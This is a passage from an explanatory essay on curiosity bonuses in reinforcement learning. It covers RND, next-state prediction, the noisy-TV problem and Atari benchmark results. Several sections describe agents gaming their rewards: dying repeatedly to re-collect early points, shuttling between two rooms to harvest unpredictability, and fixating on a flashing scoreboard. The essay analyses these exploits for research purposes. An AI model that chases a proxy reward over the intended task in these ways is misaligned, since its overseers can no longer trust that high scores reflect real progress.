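Under an episodic return, V(restart) drops out of the inequality, and at game over the agent loses everything it might have found later. Burda and colleagues argued that this makes an agent too cautious to explore well. They imagined a player, Alice, attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably fail and lose the game, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. For a human player, the real penalty for failing is the tedium of replaying the early part of the game. An agent with an episodic return treats the same failure as the end of all reward.

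Suppose the secret room is worth 10, staying in the rooms Alice already knows is worth 4, and starting again is worth 2. Under an episodic return, she should attempt the manoeuvre only if her chance of success is above 4/10, or 40%. Under a non-episodic return, the chance p must satisfy 10p + 2(1 − p) > 4, so it only has to be above 25%. At a 30% chance of success, she should therefore attempt the manoeuvre under a non-episodic return but not under an episodic one.

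Burda and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge by training agents on the RND bonus alone and measuring both the score and the number of rooms found over each training run. The agents with non-episodic returns did best on both measures. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, which gives more weight to distant rewards, increased the number of rooms found further, and one run found 21 of the 24. Four of the five runs with this setting reached a best score of 6,700, although the agents received no reward for points. The scores were not consistently that high, because an agent has no reason to keep collecting the same objects once they are familiar.

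When the researchers added the score to the reward, agents with the non-episodic bonus still found more rooms, but by a smaller margin, and the average score was about the same. The researchers thought the score probably preserved useful behaviour that an agent driven by curiosity alone would drop.

Later work suggests that an agent can explore well without non-episodic returns. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) introduced a curiosity method that predicts its own learned features several steps ahead. Trained on its bonus alone with episodic returns, the agent visited more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average over three runs, against 17 for the best published RND result. In the same experiments, a new implementation of RND with episodic returns found fewer rooms than the published version, as expected from the Alice argument, but it caught up when its policy network had a memory of earlier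 screens. Cutting the return off at game over therefore seems to hold RND back, but adding memory to the policy network can make up for the loss.

The Alice argument also assumes that someone restarts the game. Burda and colleagues rightly limited it to simulated environments, since failures elsewhere can be irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning without resets, gives the example of a robot that drops an object outside its reach. If every step carries at least some fixed risk of such a failure, the chance of avoiding one forever is zero. At a risk of one in a thousand per step, the agent has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. The curious Atari agents did not face this risk because their games restarted as usual. Only the calculation of the return ignored the break between one game and the next.

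### Dying to collect the same points again

Burda and colleagues warned against ignoring game over for the score, even if ignoring it helps exploration. An agent could find a reward near the start of the game, get itself killed, and repeat the cycle forever.

To see how tempting this could be, suppose that the first reward of +1 comes after 100 steps, and that dying and getting back to the same reward takes 120 more. With a discount factor of 0.999, the cycle is worth

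γ¹⁰⁰ / (1 − γ¹²⁰) ≈ 0.905 / 0.113 ≈ 8.0.

Suppose also that an agent finds another +1 every 300 steps if it plays on. Its return is then 0.905/0.259, or about 3.5, so dying gives more than twice the return of playing on. The cycle of dying and restarting would be an exploit in the full sense, because the return used in training would rise while the score in each game stayed at a single reward. If the return instead stops at game over, dying after the first reward yields only 0.9, and playing on is better.

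A curiosity bonus is harder to farm this way because it fades as the agent keeps seeing the same screens, whereas a key or a jewel earns the same points in every game. RND therefore combines a non-episodic return for the bonus with an episodic return for the score, and estimates the two values separately.

OpenAI reported that a bug in its training code had set an array to zero, presumably the one that marked where games ended. The algorithm therefore treated the score's return as non-episodic, which can reward an agent for dying deliberately so that it can collect early points again. The researchers noticed only because the value function for the score looked "suspiciously periodic". Repeated deliberate deaths would produce that pattern, but so could accidental deaths at roughly regular intervals, because the estimate would rise before each restart as the next game's first points came closer.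 OpenAI didn't report that the agent had begun to kill itself for points. It called this its favourite bug and wrote that RND's performance improved significantly each time the team found and fixed a bug.

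## Breakout, Bowling, Mario and the wider Atari set: where curiosity and score agree

The agents in the large-scale study received no reward for points, but they outscored random play in most Atari games. A prediction-error bonus can raise the score only if something hard to predict happens to be close to something that earns points. This is true in Breakout, Bowling and Super Mario Bros., but for a different reason in each game.

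### Breakout: a broken wall is harder to predict

Burda and colleagues attributed the rising score in Breakout to the pattern of remaining bricks, which gets more complicated with each hit. The agent therefore keeps finding something new and collects points as a by-product. The wall starts with 108 bricks, which allows far more patterns than the predictor could be trained on. Gaps also make the ball's path harder to predict, because the ball may hit a brick or slip through a hole instead of bouncing back in much the same way each time, as it does off an intact wall.

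OpenAI found that the bonus spiked early in training when the agent saw a new configuration of bricks, and again when the agent first cleared the level after several hours.

These spikes show that breaking bricks earned a bonus, at least early on. The score is weaker evidence of this, because an agent that only tried to keep the ball in play would also score well. Every return in Breakout sends the ball back towards the bricks, whereas keeping the ball in play in Pong did nothing for the score. The spikes don't show how much of the agent's skill came from the bonus for bricks.

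### Bowling: a high score for the wrong reason

OpenAI reported that in Bowling, the curiosity-only agent played better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. The researchers thought the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

The curiosity-driven agent probably does well in Bowling partly because the agent it is compared with learns from a weak signal. With clipped rewards, a roll that adds one pin to the score can earn as much as a roll that adds nine, so an agent trained on them gains little by improving a mediocre roll. But the flash appears only after the best roll in the game.

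If OpenAI is right, the agent bowled strikes because it was drawn to the flashing scoreboard, just as it might have been drawn to a television showing static. If the scoreboard had flashed after gutter balls instead, the same training should have produced gutter balls. This would be the reverse of an exploit, because the agent did what the game's designers wanted. But it did so for a reason unrelated to the points, so its high score is not evidence that curiosity captures the aim of bowling.

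OpenAI guessed that the scoreboard explained the agent's strikes but reported no test of this. Ten pins falling over are also harder to predict than a ball rolling into the gutter, and that alone might explain the strikes. The predictor's input includes the last four screens, so it should eventually learn to predict a regular flash. If an agent retrained with the scoreboard covered still bowled strikes, the pins would be the better explanation.

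### Super Mario Bros.: new scenery lies ahead

A Mario level runs from left to right and the screen doesn't scroll back, so anything the agent hasn't seen is usually further ahead. OpenAI called the curiosity bonus "particularly well-aligned" with the goal of advancing through the levels, because the agent can't predict the details of an area before reaching it.

The agreement between curiosity and score doesn't help when the agent can't reach the next area. The 2017 ICM agent got through more than 30% of Mario's first level, and Pathak and colleagues attributed its failure to go further to a pit at the 38% mark. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that falls in dies without seeing the other side, so it gets no evidence that there is more of the level to explore.

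The same group found that curiosity training can undo progress. An agent trained on Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training. After 1.5 million iterations of additional curiosity training on Level 3, the average was only 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become familiar. A reward for distance would have continued for the part it had already mastered, but the curiosity bonus had almost disappeared. With so little left to learn from, the agent's policy slowly degenerated.

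In 2018 Burda and colleagues trained Mario agents about 100 times longer than in the 2017 experiment and with a better learning algorithm, PPO. With 128 parallel copies of the game, the agent passed several levels. With 2,048 copies, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They also removed the end-of-episode signal, so a disguised reward for survival can't explain this result, though it might explain the 2017 one.

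The run with 2,048 copies also used 16 times as much play per training update, and the researchers compared the two runs after equal numbers of updates. They made no claim about efficiency, but concluded that a curious agent should improve as the underlying learning algorithm improves, which seems right. Curiosity guided the agents in both years, but the 2018 agent had far more attempts at each obstacle.

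Training on Level 1-1 also helped the agents explore Level 1-2, whether the bonus used random features or inverse dynamics features. On Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme, only the agents with inverse dynamics features benefited.

### Counting the whole suite

Across the 48 Atari games, Burda and colleagues reported that agents with inverse dynamics features collected more game reward than a random player in 75% of games, and agents with random features in 70%. Their appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of training. All four figures are well above the roughly 50% expected by chance if the agents were no better than random.

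Beating a random player is a low bar, however. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) scored the same agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. It also added a control agent that received a small constant reward at every step and kept the end-of-episode signal, so it could earn more reward only by staying alive. The results cover 47 games.

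| Training | Median score | Mean score | Games above random | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, inverse dynamics features | 8.5% | 24.5% | 34 | 5 |
| Curiosity, random features | 7.3% | 29.0% | 36 | 6 |
| Constant reward for staying alive | 0.7% | 57.7% | 26 | 8 |
| DQN trained on the score for 10 million steps | 9.9% | 28.1% | 41 | 7 |

In the typical game, curiosity closed less than a tenth of the gap between random and human play. That is remarkable for an agent with no access to the score, since DQN did only slightly better after training on the score for 10 million steps. The survival agent did very well in a few games but hardly better than random in the typical one. Staying alive therefore explains some of the most impressive scores, but not why curiosity helped a little in so many games.

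The two papers differ on which features won more often. Of 48 games, 75% is 36 and 70% is about 34. The table has the same two numbers the other way round, so one paper may have the labels swapped.

### Atlantis, Ice Hockey and the game-designer explanation

Burda and colleagues reported that the curious agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggested that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly, but they didn't work out which explanation applied to which game.

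Ice Hockey looks like a case of the first. As in Pong, both sides play on one unchanging field, and a goal at either end leads to a similar restart, so the agent sees nothing new when it wins. In Atlantis the player fires fixed guns at ships passing over a city. A random player fires often and hits some of them, so an agent that gets little curiosity reward from shooting could easily score lower. Both explanations are guesses that videos of the agents might confirm.

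Burda and colleagues suggested that curiosity and score often agree because of how games are designed. Designers guide players through a curriculum, rewarding them with new places and challenges as they improve, so an agent that seeks novelty will follow the same path. If this is right, curiosity should do well in games with levels to pass through and badly in games that repeat a single contest. Mario, Pong and Ice Hockey fit that pattern.

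Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) provide a more systematic test in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded up to seven agents playing each of Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, which gave 26 pairs of agent and game. For each pair they calculated three quantities that a curious agent might maximise: how varied the screens it saw were, how much information its experience contained about how the game works, and how much its actions influenced the next screen. They compared these with the agent's score and with its similarity to human players, measured by the overlap between the screens each had seen.

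| Quantity | Correlation with score | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of screens | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gained | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Influence over the next screen | 0.41 | 0.66 |

This supports the idea that games keep showing new things to people who play them. It gives less support to the idea that designers award points for novelty, because the correlations with the score are much weaker. Even the high correlations are somewhat inflated. An agent that sees few different screens can't overlap much with a human player, so the similarity measure partly depends on variety. One agent also never pressed a button and came last on every measure, which pushes all the correlations up.

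Bowling fits the designer explanation only loosely. Designers make the scoreboard flash to congratulate the player, so in a sense the agent responded to a signal meant to mark success. But designers also use flashes and explosions to mark failure, and a prediction-error bonus doesn't distinguish success from failure.

The explanation also suggests that curiosity alone should work less well as games demand more than reaching the next screen. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of test environments built from Game Boy games, reports that curiosity can't clear them by itself, although rewarding agents for unfamiliar screens regularly uncovered behaviours that use a game's special mechanics. On Atari, curiosity alone reaches a median of 7% to 8% of human performance, so the paper's claim that it can entirely remove the need for extrinsic rewards in such simpler environments doesn't hold for a typical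 Atari game.

A stronger novelty bonus can do better in games where points are plentiful. *Never Give Up* (2020) introduced an agent that combines RND with a second bonus for novelty within the current game. Without any extrinsic reward, it averaged above human level on five Atari games with frequent rewards. One or two games may account for much of that average, but the result shows that the agreement between novelty and score isn't limited to bonuses based on next-state prediction.

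### Adding the bonus to the score

Most people who use a curiosity bonus have a score and want to know whether the bonus helps raise it. Burda and colleagues ran a side experiment on five games with sparse rewards, training three agents per setting for 100 million frames. They reported that the bonus improved performance in four of the five games, including Freeway. The means and standard errors for the other games are below.

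| Game | Score only | Score plus curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 999 ± 221 | 1,165 ± 54 |
| Venture | 0 ± 0 | 416 ± 416 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,783 ± 692 | 2,505 ± 5 |
| Private Eye | 5,020 ± 395 | 3,037 ± 952 |

The result is less decisive than "four out of five" suggests. In Venture, the average over three runs equals the standard error, which means that one run scored about 1,250 and the other two scored nothing. The gain in Gravitar is smaller than the uncertainty in the results, and the gain in Montezuma's Revenge is only slightly larger. The loss in Private Eye is the clearest difference of the four relative to that uncertainty, at nearly two standard errors. The researchers wrote in the appendix that they saw no large difference, probably because they hadn't tuned the weight of the bonus.

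### Sixty games under the same conditions

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison needed to follow up these preliminary results. Earlier papers had tested their bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from the bonus. Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames per game with sticky actions, which make the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one.

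They tested ICM, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens. They compared these with two methods that use no bonus. ε-greedy exploration takes a random action with a small probability ε, here falling to 1%. Noisy Networks, or NoisyNets, add adjustable random noise to the agent's network. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings for every game. These are some of the final scores, with CTS as the pseudo-count version.

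| Game | ε-greedy | ICM | RND | CTS | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Breakout | 102 | 114 | 119 | 113 | 129 |
| Bowling | 40 | 42 | 34 | 41 | 33 |
| Ice Hockey | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
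| Atlantis | 843,635 | 742,868 | 796,360 | 752,722 | 860,326 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 11,595 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 9,556 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 32 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 2,264 |

The bonuses helped enormously in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no visible advantage in the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. In Gravitar, one of those six, every bonus did worse than ε-greedy. Over all 60 games, RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25 and lower in 34, while ICM's was higher in 22 and lower in 36. Many of these differences are tiny, but they show no sign of a general benefit. NoisyNets, which use no bonus, finished above ε-greedy in 44 games.

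Curiosity's advantage in Bowling disappears here. Adding ICM raised the score only from about 40 to 42, a much smaller gain than would be expected if curiosity about a flashing scoreboard led the agent to bowl strikes. But the bonus had a weight of only 0.005, which may have been too small to matter. The result in Enduro, a racing game, is more worrying. The ICM agent averaged 1,727 points after 10 million frames and 1,683 after 50 million, then fell to 238 and finally to 32. It may have given up racing to collect the bonus, or its training may have become unstable, and the scores are consistent with either.

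Taïga and colleagues considered whether tuning the bonuses on such an unusual game had harmed them. They tuned RND and CTS again on five other games, including Pong and Breakout, and still found that the bonuses had only limited value outside a few games. For both methods, the best weight in the second search was the smallest one tested, which suggests that less bonus was better on these games. RND already used that weight. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

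"On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment" concludes that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms, and that good results on a single game had hidden this. Rainbow, the learning algorithm used in its tests, replays surprising transitions more often during training, so it may learn from a rare reward without a bonus for revisiting it.

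This is a convincing case against using these bonuses by default, but a weaker one against RND as its inventors built it. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they had taken only the bonus from RND and left out other techniques that were critical to RND's final performance. They also used the same bonus weight for every game, whereas some later methods adjust it automatically.

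### Comparisons since then

Later work has mostly confirmed the overall result but changed the ranking of methods. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared exploration methods on 57 Atari games using PPO, the algorithm originally used with RND. RND and NoisyNets each had less than an even chance of beating plain PPO on a randomly chosen game, although NoisyNets had been the most reliable method with Rainbow.

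Whether RND helps in a particular game can also vary between studies. In James Bond, it raised the score from 722 to 840 in Taïga and colleagues' study, but greatly lowered it when Chen and colleagues added RND to PPO. We can therefore learn little about a bonus from its result in one game unless we also know the learning algorithm and the bonus's weight.

Mahankali and colleagues' own method did best in their comparison. At the start of each game, it draws a random set of rewards for different kinds of screen, gives that set to the agent as input, and adds the rewards to the score. The agent explores because its goals keep changing, not because it is rewarded for novelty. The method outperformed RND across the whole suite but failed in Montezuma's Revenge, and the researchers concluded that agents still need a novelty bonus there.

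The case for next-state prediction is weak even in Montezuma's Revenge. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that trains inside its own learned model of the game. With no exploration bonus, DreamerV2 did about as well there as Rainbow with ICM, a curiosity bonus based on next-state prediction.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have covered fewer games and were usually made to introduce a new method. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) used a language model to adjust how randomly an agent acts, and beat RND and NoisyNets in Alien, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) found that existing bonuses such as ICM and RND perform worse when the environment contains random noise, and proposed rewarding improvement in predictions instead of prediction error.

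*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested RND and several competing methods on six Atari games. In Gravitar, RND led clearly at first, then fell to the level of the paper's own method. The paper does not explain this pattern, and says it is hard to tell why agents perform as they do in games this complex.

None of these newer studies overturns the two large comparisons. A novelty bonus is worth trying when an agent otherwise finds almost no reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. For an Atari game chosen at random, neither RND nor ICM has shown a reliable advantage over simpler exploration. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites Taïga and colleagues' work for the finding that none of the bonuses beat ε-greedy. That summary is slightly too harsh, because the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy in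 one game.

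## Montezuma's Revenge with a next-state predictor: moving back and forth between two rooms

When Burda and colleagues introduced RND, they compared it with using a next-state predictor to generate the novelty bonus for the same agent in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent averaged 2,497 points with no bonus and 8,152 with RND. With the next-state predictor, it averaged only 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

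### The game and the comparison

The player explores an underground maze in which each room fills one screen, so walking off the edge of a room replaces the whole picture. The first level has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the room that completes the level lies behind two of the doors. Points come mostly from picking up objects and opening doors, so nearly all actions earn nothing. Burda and colleagues noted that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

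For the comparison, the researchers changed only the prediction task, from RND's to next-state prediction with random features. They kept the same learning algorithm, bonus scaling and non-episodic return. They expected the two agents to behave much alike, except where the next-state agent could collect a bonus from randomness in the game. The final average scores follow.

| Game | Score only | Score plus next-state bonus | Score plus RND bonus |
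|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |

The researchers noticed the movement between two rooms when they looked at what the trained agent did in Montezuma's Revenge. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and Private Eye. They didn't report how many runs ended this way or how much time the agents spent on it.

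A key is worth 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge and a door 300, so an average of 400 is consistent with an agent that takes the first key, opens one door and then makes no further progress. This agent was also rewarded for points, unlike the curiosity-only agents in Pong, but it still scored lower than an agent without curiosity. In Pitfall! the same behavior did not lower the score, because none of the agents found any points. In Venture, by contrast, the next-state bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712.

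### Why the edge of a room keeps paying

All of these agents played with sticky actions, meaning that at each step the game had a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use this setting to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of button presses. It also makes the next screen unpredictable at the edge of a room, because when the agent chooses an action that would take it into another room, the game may instead repeat the previous action and leave it where it is.

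In a simplified one-step model, the agent stands at the edge and presses the button that would take it across. It crosses with probability 0.75 and stays with probability 0.25. Let d be the distance between the features of the two possible screens. Training on squared error pulls the prediction towards the average outcome, which lies three quarters of the way from the old room's features to the new room's. The prediction is then off by 0.25d when the agent crosses and by 0.75d when it stays, so the average squared error is

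0.75 × (0.25d)² + 0.25 × (0.75d)² = 0.25 × 0.75 × d² ≈ 0.19d².

No predictor given only the screen and the chosen action can do better in this model, however long it trains. With d = 4, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it crosses and 9 when it fails to cross, an average of 3 per attempt.

Sticky actions make the next screen slightly uncertain almost everywhere, but inside a room the two possible screens differ only in the position of a small figure. If the distance between them is 0.4 instead of 4, the permanent bonus is only 0.03, a hundred times smaller, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

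The model may also explain why the agent moves back and forth instead of walking through. Repeating the previous action makes no difference if the agent was already pressing the same button. When the agent turns round at the edge, the previous action is in the opposite direction, so the outcome is uncertain again.

Suppose the agent can make one such attempt every 10 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 the researchers used for the bonus, endless attempts are worth 3 × 0.904 / 0.096, or about 28. Suppose also that an undiscovered room is 100 steps away, and that the agent could make the same kind of attempts at that room's edge. The delay reduces the value of those attempts to about 10. To make the trip worthwhile, the new room would have to give a bonus of about 49 on arrival, 16 times the average bonus at the boundary. A first visit might give that much, but the agent would probably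 have to reach the room by chance several times before training reinforced the route, and the bonus would shrink with each visit.

Scaling the bonus may make this worse. The bonus is divided by a running estimate that should fall as the rest of the game becomes predictable, which enlarges the remaining bonus.

### Evidence that sticky actions were to blame

Burda and colleagues inferred the cause from the agent's behaviour and didn't report a run of the same agent without sticky actions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) later made that comparison with BYOL-Explore, which also rewards errors in predicting future features. BYOL-Explore explored Montezuma's Revenge well on its bonus alone with ordinary controls, but its exploration stalled immediately with sticky actions. Adding the score to the reward helped only a little. Each setting had only three runs, but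 the difference was large and only the controls had changed.

The weight of the bonus probably matters too. Taïga and colleagues' ICM agent also played with sticky actions, yet it averaged 2,796 points in Montezuma's Revenge. They gave the bonus a weight of 0.005, while Burda and colleagues gave it half the weight of the score. The two studies scaled their bonuses differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a permanent reward at the boundary should matter less when the reward for points is much larger.

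The large-scale study of August 2018 had not found this problem in any of its games. One of its agents trained on the score plus a small next-state bonus explored 10 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The likely explanation is that the study's games had no sticky actions. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) used similar environments for its main tests and ran separate tests with sticky actions, noting that the added randomness can make prediction-based curiosity harder to use.

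The result seems to have surprised the researchers. OpenAI wrote that it had expected curiosity to lead the agent to new rooms, because Montezuma's Revenge is largely deterministic. The agent was trapped by randomness that the experimenters had added to the controls.

### The noisy-TV problem

The agent's behavior at the room boundary is an example of the noisy-TV problem. In the usual thought experiment, an agent rewarded for next-state prediction error finds a television showing static. It can't use one frame to predict the next, so it can keep collecting a high bonus by watching. Repeatedly tossing a coin would have the same effect. OpenAI compared such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

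The problem arises because a prediction can be wrong for several reasons. Burda and colleagues listed four in the RND paper:

1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The predictor lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

Prediction error indicates that a situation is new only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Randomness causes the error at the room boundary, and missing information can cause the same error in a game with no randomness. If what appears next depends on something off the screen, the predictor can't predict it any better than it could a coin toss. RND avoids both problems by giving the predictor a task whose answer depends only on the screen it receives as input.

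In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues had already built the thought experiment in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of +1 only for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time with curiosity.

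The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in some runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently. In those runs, it received a reward for reaching the goal as well as the curiosity bonus, so an agent that wandered away from the television and found the goal had a reason to go back, which an agent trained on curiosity alone would have lacked.

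The television slowed learning with both random features and inverse dynamics features, the kind that ICM uses. In the earlier Doom experiment, ICM solved a maze with white noise covering 40% of its view. That noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, so it didn't help infer which action the agent had taken. The television's picture does help, because it changes when the agent presses the channel button. To detect the change, the features must record something about which picture is showing, which the agent cannot predict.

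### Pokémon Red: novelty without prediction

A reward can have a similar weakness even if it involves no prediction. An example is the Pokémon Red agent that stayed in the first town, one of the cases collected by Dharna and colleagues. The training program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had already seen. At each step, it searched them for a close match to the current screen. If it found none within a set distance, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

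The town's animated water, flowers and passers-by could produce only a finite number of different screens, though possibly a very large one. For example, if the water and flowers had 8 combined phases and three characters could each stand in 20 places, one view would have 8 × 20³ = 64,000 versions.

The designer, Whidden, fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty so that small differences in the animation no longer counted as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy because the distracting changes were small compared with the change from one place to another. A threshold would not have helped the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where the unpredictable event changes the whole screen and so produces one of the largest errors in the game.

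Dharna and colleagues considered whether more abstract features would prevent the problem. An agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have found their movement novel. But it might have found another source of novelty among the abstract features. The researchers also expect such distractions to be harder to identify in more complex tasks.

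### Paying for learning instead of error

A more general solution is to stop rewarding errors that training can't reduce, for example by rewarding improvement in predictions instead of prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing both kinds of reward in 1991. Burda and colleagues knew of methods that reward improvement but thought they required too much computation to run at scale.

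*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents a version that needs less computation, called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next screen. A second network estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The bonus is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the predictor has learned all it can about a room boundary, the two errors are equal on average, so the average bonus there falls to zero.

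The paper tested the method in MountainCar, a simple control task in which the agent drives a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its reported position and speed with random numbers. Next-state curiosity with inverse dynamics features covered 91% of the possible states without noise and only 13% with it. Learning Progress Monitoring fell from 77% to 67%, so it was much more robust than next-state curiosity but explored less when there was no noise. A reward for disagreement among several predictors fell from 91% to 61%. Each method had five runs and the results varied widely, so the experiment doesn't show whether Learning Progress Monitoring or the disagreement reward is better in noise.

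In the Atari tests, the noise was a random photograph that replaced the screen whenever the agent chose an idle action. Learning Progress Monitoring lost only 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders with this noise, while the method that had done best without noise scored nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, Learning Progress Monitoring earned points within 20 million steps, while the baselines took 40 to 50 million.

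Bhaskara and Wang subtract an estimate of the unavoidable error instead. Their agent has a second network, the critic, which learns how much error remains on each kind of transition after the predictor has trained on it. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's estimate. In the example above, the average error at a room boundary settles at 3, so the critic learns to output 3. The agent then receives a bonus of −2 for crossing and +6 for failing to cross, which averages to zero.

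They tested this in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the predictor's error on the learnable left half. Guessing halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

| How the agent explored | Final error on learnable cells |
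|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent with an ordinary prediction-error reward soon spent all its time among the random patterns, and its predictor did no better than guessing on the learnable ones. The simplest reward for improvement, which compares the error on a single observation before and after one training step, also did worse than random movement. A single observation is a poor guide to how much error is avoidable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* makes a related argument for estimating the expected earlier error instead of measuring it on one observation.

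The grid experiment shows that RND is still vulnerable to some forms of the noisy-TV problem, so OpenAI's description of it as immune is too strong. Uncertainty about which of two familiar rooms will appear next doesn't distract RND, but a screen of random noise does, because each pattern is a new input for the predictor. Jarrett and colleagues found the same weakness in a small maze where random pixels covered the agent's view when it did nothing. RND explored the maze fully without noise but did much worse when the agent could produce noise on demand.

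The critic's advantage appeared in one small grid built to contain a trap, where random movement works unusually well because nothing blocks the agent. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on complex environments such as Atari games.

The most direct evidence on the two-room problem comes from Jarrett and colleagues' own method, BYOL-Hindsight. After each transition, another network works out what was random about it and gives the predictor a summary. They explain the idea with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five. Given that fact, only a person who understands the game can explain the result.

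At a room boundary, the summary would need to record only whether the game had repeated the previous action. With that information, a trained predictor would predict the correct room, and its error could fall to zero. The summary could also defeat the purpose by containing the next screen, so the method penalises any information in the summary that was already available from the current screen and action.

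With sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, whether or not the reward included the score. Without sticky actions, it did as well as BYOL-Explore. It also beat BYOL-Explore in most of ten hard Atari games with sticky actions, though with only one run per game.

### The case for plain prediction error

Noise-robust rewards help less when there is nothing to trap the agent. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards for gathering experience to train a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. It then measured how well the resulting models supported new tasks, including controlling simulated bodies and playing Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Plain next-state error produced an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, compared with 12.8%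 for ICM, 19.8% for disagreement and 20.1% for RND.

C-TeC, a method in the comparison that rewards exploration using features learned from which observations occur close together in time, gained only 0.8%. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) had reported that an agent using C-TeC visited every cell of a large grid despite a noisy-TV region in it. Robustness to noise in that test didn't make C-TeC a good general-purpose reward.

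Keller and colleagues concluded that simple curiosity rewards often match more elaborate ones. Their comparison tested how useful the gathered experience was, not how agents cope with a deliberate source of noise, so it doesn't show that simple rewards work for agents near a television or with unreliable controls. Before choosing plain prediction error, an experimenter should check whether the agent can trigger large random changes in what it sees. In Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test setting was enough to make such changes possible.

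## Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation: new rooms, then repeated danger

The next-state agent kept crossing between two rooms because its bonus depended on a forecast that no network could get right. Random network distillation (RND) bases its bonus only on the screen the agent has just reached, so it needs no forecast. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents got much further, and in one run an agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level. But once these agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often stayed near the objects most likely to kill them.

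### The algorithm

RND uses two neural networks, each of which turns a screen into a list of numbers. The *target network* f keeps its random starting weights throughout training, so it always gives the same output for the same screen. The *predictor network* f̂ is trained to reproduce that output. In Burda and colleagues' standard setup, each round of training has five steps.

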